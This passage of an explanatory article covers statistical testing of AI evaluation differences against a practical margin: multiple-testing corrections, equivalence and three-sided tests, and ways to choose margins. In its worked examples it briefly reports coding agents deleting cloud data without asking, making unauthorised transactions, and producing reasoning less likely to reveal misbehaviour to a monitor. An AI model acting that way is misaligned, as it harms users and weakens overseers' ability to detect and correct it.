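# Testing whether AI evaluation differences exceed a size that matters

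## Why is a test against zero not enough for an evaluation report?

An AI evaluation report gives a model's scores on many tests, usually next to the scores of an older model or a rival. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. One from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, covers at least fourteen capability benchmarks, as well as harmful requests, child safety, political bias, honesty and the misuse of agents. Readers mostly want to know where the new model really differs from the old one.

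The standard statistical tool is a test against zero, which checks whether the observed difference on each metric is larger than chance would plausibly produce between two equally good models. Many reports skip this test, so using it improves on common practice. But with enough test items, differences too small to matter will pass the test, and over a long list of metrics, so will some differences that don't exist.

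### Scores, differences and their errors

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, and in the simplest case a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a huge unseen pool of similar ones. We want to know the score on the whole pool, but the observed score only estimates it, because a different draw would have given a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For right-or-wrong answers it equals √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. A model that solves 65.5% of 5,000 maths problems therefore has a standard error of √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Because the formula takes the square root of n, halving the error requires four times as many questions.

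In Miller's running example, two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, score 65.5% and 63.0% on the maths benchmark, an observed difference of 2.5 points. The true difference, written θ, is the difference we would observe with unlimited test items and runs. The estimate of 2.5 points has a standard error of 0.7 points in Miller's table, or 0.68 before rounding.

The p-value measures how poorly the data fit a stated hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's position, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In a test against zero, the specified model has θ = 0. The observed difference of 2.5 points is about 3.7 standard errors from zero. If the AI models were equally good, an estimate at least that far from zero, in either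 direction, would occur about twice in 10,000 draws, so p ≈ 0.0002. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which for a normally distributed error means an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 0.0002 is not the probability that the AI models are equally good, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar specifically warn against.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 1.2 to 3.8 points. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The interval is also the set of all values that the corresponding test would not reject, which is how the textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines it. It therefore excludes zero exactly when the test against zero is significant.

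A larger difference is not necessarily a significant one. On HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark with only 164 problems, Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points. This gap is wider than the one in maths, but it is not significant because the interval includes zero, running from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's.

### A large enough sample makes 0.3 points significant

Suppose the true difference between two models on some metric is 0.3 points. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the test against zero is significant about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% expected if there were no difference. The developer then adds test items until the standard error falls to 0.05 points. The models haven't changed, but the true difference is now six standard errors from zero, and the test fails to detect it only about three times in 100,000. A typical p-value would be around two in a billion,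 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points.

If two models disagree on one question in ten, it takes about 400,000 questions for an observed gap of 0.1 points to be statistically significant. Few single benchmarks are near that size, so this extreme case is still uncommon, but slightly larger gaps can be significant on existing benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. At the same rate of disagreement, the standard error of the gap is 0.27 points, so any observed gap above roughly half a point is significant.

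Wasserstein and Lazar write that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) imagines a reviewer complaining that p is below 0.001 but the improvement is only 0.3%. He recommends reporting the size of the effect and its confidence interval first, and the p-value last.

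That is good advice for one headline comparison. In a table of 40 metrics, however, each reader must judge by eye which intervals lie far enough from zero, and those judgments have no known error rate. The size that matters also depends on the metric. A team choosing a coding assistant would probably ignore a difference of 0.3 points in accuracy, while a rise of 0.3 points in the rate of dangerous answers might stop a release.

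### Forty metrics produce two false findings

Suppose a report compares two models on 40 metrics and the models do not truly differ on any of them. Each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, so the report will contain an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false findings, however strongly the metrics correlate. The chance of at least one false finding depends on the correlation. For m independent tests at level α, Hemerik gives this chance as 1 − (1 − α)^m, which is 87% for 40 tests at 5%.

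Smaller comparisons have the same problem. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that the chance of at least one false claim is about 26% if the tests are independent and about 19% in simulation.

A correction for multiple tests should count every test the analyst ran, including any not reported. A ranking of nine models shows eight gaps between neighbours but implies 36 pairwise comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, ranks nine models on MMLU and corrects for all 36. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, each with a p-value of 0.065. Running 40 tests and reporting only the four significant ones is worse than forgetting a correction, because readers cannot correct for tests they don't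 know about. Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values reported this way "essentially uninterpretable".

### The differences a report picks out run large

Even when a picked difference is real, its reported size tends to be too big. The estimates that clear a threshold are disproportionately those which luck pushed upward. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved this for normally distributed estimates. Among significant results the average estimated magnitude exceeds the true one, and the relative excess grows as the power of the test (its chance of detecting the true difference) falls. Their formula, applied to a true difference of 0.3 points, gives these values:

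| Standard error (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average magnitude of the significant estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7% | 1.67 |
| 0.30 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 52% | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 85% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 0.30 |

In the top row, an estimate has to exceed 1.37 points to count as significant, so every significant estimate is more than four times the size of the true difference. About one in eight of them even favours the wrong model. In the bottom row the exaggeration is gone, but a trivial difference is significant almost every time. Van Zwet and Cator also show that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than their nominal 95%. A stricter significance threshold, the usual correction for multiple tests, makes the exaggeration worse.

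Picking out the top-ranked model tends to overstate its score, just as picking out significant differences tends to overstate their size. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that score were due to luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

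To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on one half of the tasks and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the error on a full leaderboard is smaller than 2.38 points, but the correction removes most of it. A report on only two models can have the same bias if its summary highlights the largest differences in the table.

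### Two ways to limit wrong declarations

Declaring a difference means stating in the report that it exists. The older way to limit wrong declarations is to control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one wrong declaration in the whole report. The simplest method, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. With 40 metrics and a rate of 5%, an analyst can declare a difference only if p ≤ 0.00125. This method works however the metrics are correlated, but at a standard error of 0.7 points, it raises the smallest difference an analyst can declare from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

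Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that controlling the familywise error rate is often stricter than necessary. It is the right approach when a single error would overturn the overall conclusion, as when a hospital picks one new treatment from those that beat the standard. When the conclusion rests on many separate findings, a small proportion of errors does little harm. Most of an evaluation report seems closer to this second case, but a single safety metric on which a release depends calls for familywise control.

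Their alternative is the false discovery rate, or FDR. Let R be the number of differences declared and V the number of those declared wrongly. The FDR is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when R is zero. Benjamini (2010) recalls in *Discovering the false discovery rate* that this convention for zero worried early readers of the manuscript. It is needed because, if no true differences exist, V/R equals one whenever anything is declared. An average taken only over reports that declare something would then always be one, and no procedure could control it. With the convention, the FDR in that situation equals the familywise error rate. When some differences are real, the FDR can be much lower than the familywise error rate, so controlling it can let the analyst declare more differences.

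The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR below a chosen level q. For m tests the steps are:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank r whose p-value is at most rq/m.
3. Declare the r differences with the smallest p-values, and no others.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure (BH) to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. At q = 0.05, the fourth is below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133. The fifth is above its threshold of 0.0167, and all the later ones are above theirs, so four differences are significant under BH. Only the first three are significant under Bonferroni's fixed threshold of 0.0033, which excludes the fourth, the difference in deaths.

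Step 2 uses the largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold, so it is a mistake to stop at the first failure. An exercise in Hemerik's book has five ordered p-values of 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. At q = 0.05, the first two miss their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02, but the third just meets its threshold of 0.03, so all three count as discoveries.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, when the tests are independent, their procedure keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) to at most q times the share of comparisons with no true difference. If 30 of 40 metrics have no true difference, q = 0.05 gives an FDR of at most 3.75%. This guarantee is an average over many uses of the procedure, so the share of false findings in any one report can be higher.

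*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on training language models to flatter users less, applied BH at q = 0.05 to all 166 of its tests, and 77 passed. It interprets this as meaning that, in expectation, no more than 5% of those 77 findings are false. BH does not strictly guarantee that, because once the number of rejections is known, the expected fraction of errors among them may differ from the chosen level, as the statistician Ernst Wit pointed out in a comment printed with Benjamini's paper.

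A test against zero counts a declared difference as an error only if the true difference is exactly zero. If all 40 metrics have a true difference of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.05, an analyst who applies the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to tests against zero will almost certainly declare all 40 differences nonzero. The false discovery rate is zero because all 40 declarations are correct, but they don't help a reader who cares only about differences of a point or more.

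The remedy is to change what counts as a wrong declaration. Before seeing any results, the evaluators fix a margin δ for each metric, the smallest difference they judge to matter. Values between −δ and +δ form the null band, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference θ lies inside it. A difference outside the band is material. The analyst declares a difference only when the data rule out the entire band, and keeps the expected share of declarations that are wrong below a set level. If δ is 1 point, declaring a difference is wrong when the true difference is 0.3 points. If the report prints confidence intervals only for the declared metrics, it also needs a matching limit on the false coverage rate, the expected share of those intervals that miss the true value.

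## How is “larger than a size that matters” written as a hypothesis?

The null hypothesis is that the true difference θ lies inside the null band, or |θ| ≤ δ. It is an interval null hypothesis because it covers a range of values, and testing it is often called minimum-effect testing. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954, reprinted in 2012), distinguished statistical from material significance and derived a test of the hypothesis that two population means differ by no more than a stated amount.

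If the data rule out the band from −δ to δ, then either θ > δ, and the new model scores higher by more than the margin, or θ < −δ, and it scores lower by more than the margin. *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (Weinstein and Yekutieli, 2014) treats this pair of claims as an extension of finding a difference's sign. When δ = 0, the analyst only has to say whether θ is above or below zero. When δ is positive, the data must show that θ is above δ or below −δ.

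The margin can differ by direction. *The Least Difference in Means* (Corliss, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests each direction separately with its own threshold. This would suit a metric where a small rise in dangerous answers matters more than an equally small fall. The examples below use one margin for both directions.

### The worst case is the edge of the band

The arithmetic is simplest in units of the standard error. Let y be the estimated difference divided by its standard error, and express θ and δ in the same units. Then y is normally distributed around θ with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when |y| reaches some threshold c, which happens with probability

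Φ(θ − c) + Φ(−θ − c),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the chance of an estimate above c, and the second is the chance of one below −c. As θ moves up from zero, the first term grows faster than the second shrinks. Within the band, a false rejection is therefore most likely at the edge, where θ = δ or θ = −δ, and a threshold that is strict enough there is strict enough everywhere inside. So the analyst computes the p-value as if the true difference sat exactly on the edge:

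p = Φ(δ − |y|) + Φ(−δ − |y|).

With δ = 0 the two terms are equal and the formula gives the ordinary two-sided p-value. For other margins, the smallest |y| with p ≤ 0.05 has to be found numerically:

| Margin δ (standard errors) | Smallest significant \|y\| | Distance beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 | 4.14 | 1.64 |

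At a margin of zero, the permitted 5% is split between very high and very low estimates. If θ sits on the upper edge of a wide band, an estimate beyond the lower edge is almost impossible, so nearly all of the 5% is available for very high estimates. Once the margin is about one standard error or more, the estimate must lie 1.645 standard errors beyond it.

Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, works out the same test for an average of n measurements. The standard error shrinks as n grows, so a fixed margin spans more standard errors and the critical value rises in proportion to √n. As n grows, the chance of rejection approaches one if the true difference is outside the band and zero if it is strictly inside. When the true difference is 0.3 points and the standard error is 0.05, a test against zero almost always rejects. With a margin of 1 point, the estimate would have to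 exceed 1.08 points for the test to reject, which is practically impossible. Abadie adds that if δ is very small, a rejection is again nearly as uninformative as a rejection of zero.

Suppose a new model leads an old one by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a margin of 2. The estimate is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the test against zero gives p ≈ 0.0003. But it is only 0.9 points, or 1.1 standard errors, above the margin. With y = 3.625 and δ = 2.5, the formula gives p = Φ(−1.125) + Φ(−6.125) ≈ 0.13. If the true lead were exactly 2 points, a lead of 2.9 or more would occur in about one draw in eight, so the analyst cannot declare a material difference. Declaring one would require an estimate of at least 3.3 points.

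A reader who disagrees with the margin can still use this result, because the estimate would have passed the test for any margin up to 2.9 − 1.645 × 0.8, or about 1.6 points. *Topconfects*, a 2019 paper on gene activity, treats this number as a confidence bound on the size of the difference. Corliss and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of this bound and recommend reporting it so that scientists with different thresholds can each run their own test without reanalysing the data.

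### A significant result with a large estimate is not enough

An estimate above δ is weak evidence that the true difference is above δ, even if the estimate is also significantly different from zero. The lead of 2.9 points meets both conditions, but a rule that declares every such difference larger than δ has a high error rate. If θ is exactly 2, half of all estimates land above 2, and at a standard error of 0.8 all of those are also significant against zero. The rule therefore produces a wrong declaration 50% of the time, and still does so 27% of the time if θ is 1.5. Adding test items reduces the error rate at 1.5 but leaves it at 50% when θ is 2.

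Correcting for multiple tests does not fix this. Suppose all 40 metrics in a report have a true difference of 1.5 points and a standard error of 0.5. About six of the estimates will exceed 2 points by chance. Each of those is at least four standard errors from zero, so it easily remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and is wrongly declared larger than the 2-point margin.

Researchers who compare the activity of thousands of genes have long filtered results by both FDR and size, but their software guides now warn against it. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a 2016 guide to the edgeR package, notes that applying the two cutoffs together fails to control the FDR correctly. *Filtering, FDR and power* (2010) likewise notes that a list shortened after testing may not have the percentage of false positives estimated for the full list. In its simulations, some combinations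 of methods still controlled the FDR but did not increase power. Both papers recommend building the size threshold into the test itself.

The same confusion is common in medicine. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, calls it naive to conclude that the true difference equals the observed one just because the result is significant and the observed difference is clinically relevant.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

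To support the claim that θ lies inside the band, the analyst has to reverse the hypotheses, making |θ| ≥ δ the null, and reject both θ ≤ −δ and θ ≥ δ. Failing to reject the interval null does not show that the difference is small, because a test on a noisy benchmark will usually fail to reject it whatever the true difference is.

The standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests (TOST) to show that a difference is negligible. One tests the null hypothesis θ ≤ −δ and the other tests θ ≥ δ, each at the 5% level. The analyst concludes that the difference is negligible only if both tests reject, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, since that interval leaves out 5% on each side.

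With a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 0.8, the estimate must be within 0.68 points of zero to pass. If the standard error exceeds 0.61 times the margin, here 1.22 points, the 90% interval is wider than the band from −2 to 2, and no estimate can pass. A small benchmark may therefore be too imprecise to show that two models are practically equal, even when their scores are identical.

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, Patra and Jha (2026) stress that calling a difference negligible is a separate claim from calling it exactly zero. An estimate of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.05 is clearly not zero, but it is also clearly negligible if the margin is 2 points.

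### Four verdicts

An analyst who runs all three tests (against zero, against the band, and for equivalence) can reach four verdicts. The table shows one estimate for each verdict, with a standard error of 0.8 and a margin of 2 points.

| Estimate | 90% interval | p against zero | p against the band | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.7 to 5.3 | < 0.0001 | 0.006 | Material |
| 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 0.62 | 0.98 | Negligible |
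| 2.9 | 1.6 to 4.2 | 0.0003 | 0.13 | Non-zero, size unclear |
| 1.2 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.84 | Undetermined |

If a difference is both non-zero and negligible, "negligible" is the more useful verdict to print.

Readers are most likely to misread the third row. Some researchers run both a test against zero and an equivalence test, and conclude that a difference is large if it is significant but fails the equivalence test. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, call this practice common but flawed, because neither test checks whether the difference exceeds the margin. The 2.9-point lead fails the equivalence test only because its interval extends above 2, but the interval also extends down to 1.6, which is below the margin.

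### Three-sided testing

Several methods produce verdicts like these, and they differ mainly in how far beyond the margin an estimate has to be. *Three‐sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) presents one designed for clinical trials. It divides the possible true differences into three regions, for inferiority, equivalence and superiority, and tests each region as a null hypothesis. Exactly one of the three hypotheses is true, so the analyst can wrongly reject at most one, and the tests need no correction for multiple testing. Statisticians call this the partitioning principle.

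Isager and Fitzgerald apply the method with two intervals. A difference is material if its 95% interval lies entirely outside the band, and negligible if its 90% interval lies entirely inside. In their example, a company tests a sales tactic and considers a difference under $10,000 a month per branch too small to matter. Branches using the tactic sell $18,000 more, with a standard error of $3,000. The 95% interval runs from about $12,100 to $23,900, so the company makes the tactic compulsory. It would have banned the tactic after a material loss, left the choice to branches after a negligible result, and continued the experiment after an inconclusive one.

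The method is easy to apply to intervals that a report already includes. Goeman and colleagues point out that it also has more power than the usual two-sided approach to show that one treatment is not materially worse than another. A developer replacing a model with a cheaper one may need to show this.

The recipe's weakness is that its 95% interval is stricter than necessary. An estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors beyond the margin to count as material, although 1.645 is enough when the band is wide. The recipe allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side of the band, but when the true difference is on one edge, an error on the far side is very unlikely. With a standard error of 0.8 and a margin of 2, a true difference of 4 points has a 71% chance of being judged material under this rule and an 80% chance under the exact test. DESeq2, a package for analysing gene activity, is just as strict.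 *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (2014) describes the package's p-value against the band as twice the near-side term, which for the 2.9-point lead would be 0.26 instead of 0.13.

### Classification tests

*Classification testing* (Eggers and Li, 2026) removes that slack by calculating separate thresholds for each ratio of margin to standard error, so that the chance of a wrong verdict at the edge of the band is exactly 5%. It also sorts true differences into "negative and substantial", "negligible" and "positive and substantial". Its threshold for a substantial difference is the same as in the exact interval-null test above.

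They also checked the simpler rule of using a 90% interval for every verdict. In their simulations, its error rate reached 8.3% at low precision, because false declarations can then occur at both ends of the band. The problem disappears once the margin is at least about one standard error.

Eggers and Li applied their test, with a margin of 0.15 standard deviations, to a field experiment that measured 32 outcomes after regular Fox News viewers watched CNN instead. A conventional test found 16 outcomes significantly different from zero. Of those 16, the new test classified two as substantial, one as negligible and 13 as inconclusive. It classified 11 of the 16 non-significant outcomes as negligible. These counts are not corrected for testing 32 outcomes.

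One objection is that a method with more ways to reach a conclusion is too permissive. Eggers and Li answer that anyone who wants stricter evidence should lower the error rate rather than choose a weaker test. That answer works for the material verdict, but I find it less convincing for the negligible one.

 

Suppose the standard error is 2 points, as large as the margin. TOST can then never return "negligible", whereas the classification test returns it for any estimate within about 0.2 points of zero. That happens 8% of the time if the models are equal and 5% of the time if they differ by the full 2 points. The error rate is correct, but the verdict barely distinguishes equal models from models 2 points apart, and the 95% interval extends almost 4 points either side of the estimate. For an evaluation report, TOST's "undetermined" seems the better answer.

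### Second-generation p-values

Blume, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues (2017), in *Second-generation p-values*, measure how much of a confidence interval overlaps the null band. If I is the interval, usually at 95%, and H₀ is the band, the second-generation p-value is

p_δ = (length of overlap / length of I) × max{length of I / (2 × length of H₀), 1}.

A value of 0 means the interval lies entirely outside the band, and a value of 1 means it lies entirely inside. Anything in between is inconclusive. The second factor matters only if the interval is more than twice as long as the band. Without it, the small overlap fraction of a very wide interval would look like evidence of a material difference. When the factor applies, the result is at most ½.

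For the lead of 2.9 points, the 95% interval runs from 1.33 to 4.47 and the band from −2 to 2. They overlap by 0.67 points, and the interval is 3.14 points wide, so p_δ ≈ 0.67/3.14 ≈ 0.21.

The method is appealing because it is easy to compute and favours large differences over small ones that are precisely estimated. Blume and colleagues reanalysed data on 7,128 genes. A Bonferroni correction selected 264 of them. Their method also selected 264, but 82 of those had failed the Bonferroni test.

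Despite its name, p_δ is a proportion of an interval's length, not a p-value. A value of 0.21 doesn't correspond to any error rate, so an analyst cannot use it in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A value of ½ can come from a very wide interval or from a precise estimate right on the edge of the band. Because p_δ = 0 requires the whole 95% interval to lie outside the band, the method is as strict about declaring a material difference as three-sided testing is.

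Blume and colleagues also argue that the method needs no separate correction for multiple tests, because the chance of wrongly obtaining p_δ = 0 falls towards zero as the sample grows. The chance falls this way only if the true difference is strictly inside the band. If the true difference is on the edge of the band, the chance stays at 2.5% however large the sample, so testing 40 metrics with such differences would wrongly produce p_δ = 0 for one of them on average.

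### The price in test items

A test against a margin needs more data, because the estimate has to be distinguished from δ instead of from zero. Let v be the variance of the per-item difference between the two models' scores. For right-or-wrong answers, v is about 0.2 if the models disagree on a fifth of the items. To detect a true difference θ with 80% power, the gap between θ and the margin must equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

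n = v × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (θ − δ)².

For a two-sided test against zero, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and δ is zero. With v = 0.2 and a margin of 2 points, the approximate numbers of items are:

| True difference (points) | Items needed against zero | Items needed against a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,740 | 12,400 |
| 4 | 980 | 3,090 |
| 5 | 630 | 1,370 |
| 8 | 250 | 340 |

The margin roughly doubles the number of items needed if the true difference is 5 points, and multiplies it by seven if the true difference is 3 points. The 95% interval rule of three-sided testing would raise the number needed from 1,370 to about 1,740.

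Clinical trial designers usually choose a sample size that puts the difference they would not like to miss at 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80% power against zero. Senn warns that if they also require the estimate to reach that difference, the chance of success drops to 50%. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above it lowers the chance further. An evaluator who set the margin at 5 points and correctly expected a true difference of 5 would get a material verdict only 5% of the time, however many items they added. Senn's solution is to judge results by a smaller difference than the one used for planning, as in the table, where the margin is 2 and the planning difference is 5.

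With little data, a margin can eliminate almost every finding. Weinstein and Yekutieli reanalysed a brain-imaging study of 16 people, which correlated activity at each point in the brain with a measure of loss aversion. They could determine the sign of 36,131 correlations, but could show that only nine were beyond 0.2 in either direction.

A negligible verdict can require more items than a material one. With v at 0.2 and a margin of 2 points, an evaluator comparing two truly equal models needs about 4,280 items for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

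## How large must a difference be to matter?

The examples so far assumed a margin of 2 points. In practice, someone has to choose δ for each metric and justify it, either from the consequences of a difference or from past scores. The two metrics below, one for capability and one for safety, show the margins these approaches produce.

The capability metric is the share of coding tasks that an AI agent solves, as on SWE-bench Verified. The safety metric is the rate of severe misbehaviour flags in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and simulated how the new GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol would each continue them. An automated monitor then flagged misbehaviour. A severe flag means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.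 Astra received 34 severe flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

### Margins from consequences

A margin is easiest to defend when it comes from a decision that the difference would change. In an example from Patra and Jha, a school district considering a reading app decides before the study that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licence fees and teachers' time.

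A team choosing a coding agent can do a similar calculation. Suppose it gives the agent 5,000 tasks a month, and each failure takes a developer half an hour to fix. If benchmark points carry over to the team's own tasks, a model that scores one point higher fails 50 fewer tasks a month, which saves 25 hours. Switching models takes 300 hours of retesting, which averages 25 hours a month if the team keeps the new model for a year. The margin is therefore 1 point. For a team with ten times as many tasks and the same retesting time, it would be 0.1 points, so one published margin cannot suit every reader.

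A severe action has no such price, but evaluators can count how many more would occur per million tasks. Sol has about 1,346 severe flags per million tasks and Astra about 627. Suppose a developer expects ten million tasks a month and would add a safeguard if severe actions rose by 500 a month. The margin is then 50 per million, or 0.005 percentage points, which is 1/200 of the coding margin.

This count makes sense only if the test tasks resemble real use. OpenAI's simulation comes fairly close, though the company treats it mainly as a signal about internal use. Many safety tests are deliberately harder than real use. In OpenAI's adversarial workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, even with instructions on when to ask for approval. That rate does not imply 43,000 unauthorised transactions per million ordinary tasks.

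Such a small margin is also hard to test. If two models both had Astra's true rate, evaluators would need about 3.1 million tasks, 57 times as many as OpenAI used, for an 80% chance of showing that one is worse than the other by less than 50 flags per million. With fewer tasks, the verdict will usually be "undetermined". If evaluators widened the margin until the test passed, they would be treating hundreds of severe actions per million as unimportant.

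### Margins from past scores

Past scores are easier to obtain than evidence about the consequences of a difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models within one tier and set a margin of 5 points, because the gap to another tier was 30 to 48 points. That margin is reasonable for someone choosing between tiers, but the gap between tiers doesn't help someone choosing among the eight models decide how large a difference matters.

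Another way to set the margin is to use the typical score gap between successive releases, since users might notice a difference of that size. Most rises in the top SWE-bench Verified score during 2025 were under a point, so the margin there would be under a point too. But a margin set this way depends on how fast scores on the benchmark are rising.

If the margin is half the previous gain, a small gain on one test can exceed it while a larger gain on another falls short. Sol scored 0.5 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and 8.7 points higher on HealthBench Professional, its version for clinicians' work. The margins would then be 0.25 and 4.35 points. Astra then gained 1.3 points on HealthBench, which exceeds the margin, and 4.2 points on HealthBench Professional, which does not, although OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional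 the more informative test.

The rate of severe flags differed by 719 per million between releases. If the margin were that large, the next model could lose the whole improvement and still count as unchanged.

Evaluators can also rescore an unchanged model with a different grader version or slightly different instructions. Blume and colleagues argue that measurement precision sets a lower limit on the margin. Their example is blood pressure, which doctors read to the nearest 2 mmHg; smaller changes do not affect treatment. If new instructions alone move the coding score by 1.5 points, evaluators using a 1-point margin would attribute set-up differences to the model.

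This is only a lower limit because a precise test can detect differences that don't matter. It also differs from the standard error, which the test already accounts for. Including the standard error in the margin as well would reward developers for running small tests.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Using 0.2 standard deviations as the margin fails for rare events. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is 3.2 percentage points, so the margin would be 0.63 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 0.73%, more than sevenfold, would then count as negligible.

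### Points, ratios and log-odds

A rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.3% is an increase of 0.2 percentage points and a tripling of the rate. Evaluators can express such a change as a difference, a ratio or a change in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of how often something happens relative to how often it doesn't. The last two rows of the table describe the same result for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

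| Change | Difference (points) | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 0.1% to 0.3% | +0.2 | 3.0 | +1.10 |
| Coding tasks solved, 60.0% to 60.2% | +0.2 | 1.003 | +0.008 |
| Severe flags, 0.135% (Sol) to 0.063% (Astra) | −0.072 | 0.47 | −0.76 |
| Injections resisted, 96.23% (Sol) to 99.79% (Astra) | +3.56 | 1.04 | +2.92 |
| Injections that succeeded, 3.77% (Sol) to 0.21% (Astra) | −3.56 | 0.06 | −2.92 |

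The difference in percentage points is the best scale when test tasks resemble real use, because it converts directly into numbers of people or incidents. If the rate of harmful answers rises by 0.2 percentage points, there will be 2,000 more harmful answers per million, whatever the starting rate.

Ratios are more useful than differences for adversarial tests. If difficult prompts make harmful answers 100 times as common for both models, they also multiply the difference by 100 but leave the ratio unchanged. Assuming that the prompts scale both models' rates equally is a strong assumption, but a weaker one than treating the test rate as the real rate. But the ratio depends on which outcome the evaluators count. For example, Astra resisted 4% more injections than Sol, which is the same result as letting through 94% fewer.

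Log-odds avoid that problem, since counting the opposite outcome only reverses the sign of the difference. But a log-odds increase of 1.10 can take a rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, which adds 2,000 cases per million, or from 50% to 75%, which adds 250,000. A single log-odds margin is therefore a poor guide to harm. Several of Astra's counts are also zero, and neither ratios nor log-odds work with a zero count without adjustment.

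A ratio alone also doesn't show the scale of a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary, reports "roughly half as many flags" but not the rates. A reader can apply a margin using the counts from the full system card. If the flags are independent, the fall of 719 per million has a standard error of about 191, so it is material for any margin up to about 400 per million, including the margin of 50.

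That calculation covers only random error. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall could therefore come from the monitor missing more cases.

### When a worsening needs a smaller margin

If acting on a difference takes resources K and each point is worth L, the margin is K/L. The margin can be different for improvements and declines. In the coding example, the 1-point margin came from the 300 hours needed to switch to a better model. But if the provider retires the old model, the team has to switch anyway, and it loses 25 hours a month for every point by which the new model is worse. The team then only has to decide whether to investigate the drop. If investigating takes 60 hours, or 5 a month over a year, the margin for a decline is 5/25 = 0.2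 points.

The null band then runs from −0.2 to +1 points. With a standard error of 0.5, the team can declare a material worsening if the score drops by 1.02 points and a material improvement if it rises by 1.82. Each threshold is 1.645 standard errors beyond the nearer edge of the band.

Safety metrics often need the same asymmetry, because some harms are irreversible and the people harmed may not be those who benefit from a better model. But in a comparison of two rival models, neither is the baseline, so the margin should be the same in both directions.

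A smaller margin makes it easier to declare a regression and harder to show there was none. A developer who wants a flattering report has an incentive to set a wide margin for regressions and a narrow one for improvements.

### What reports do now

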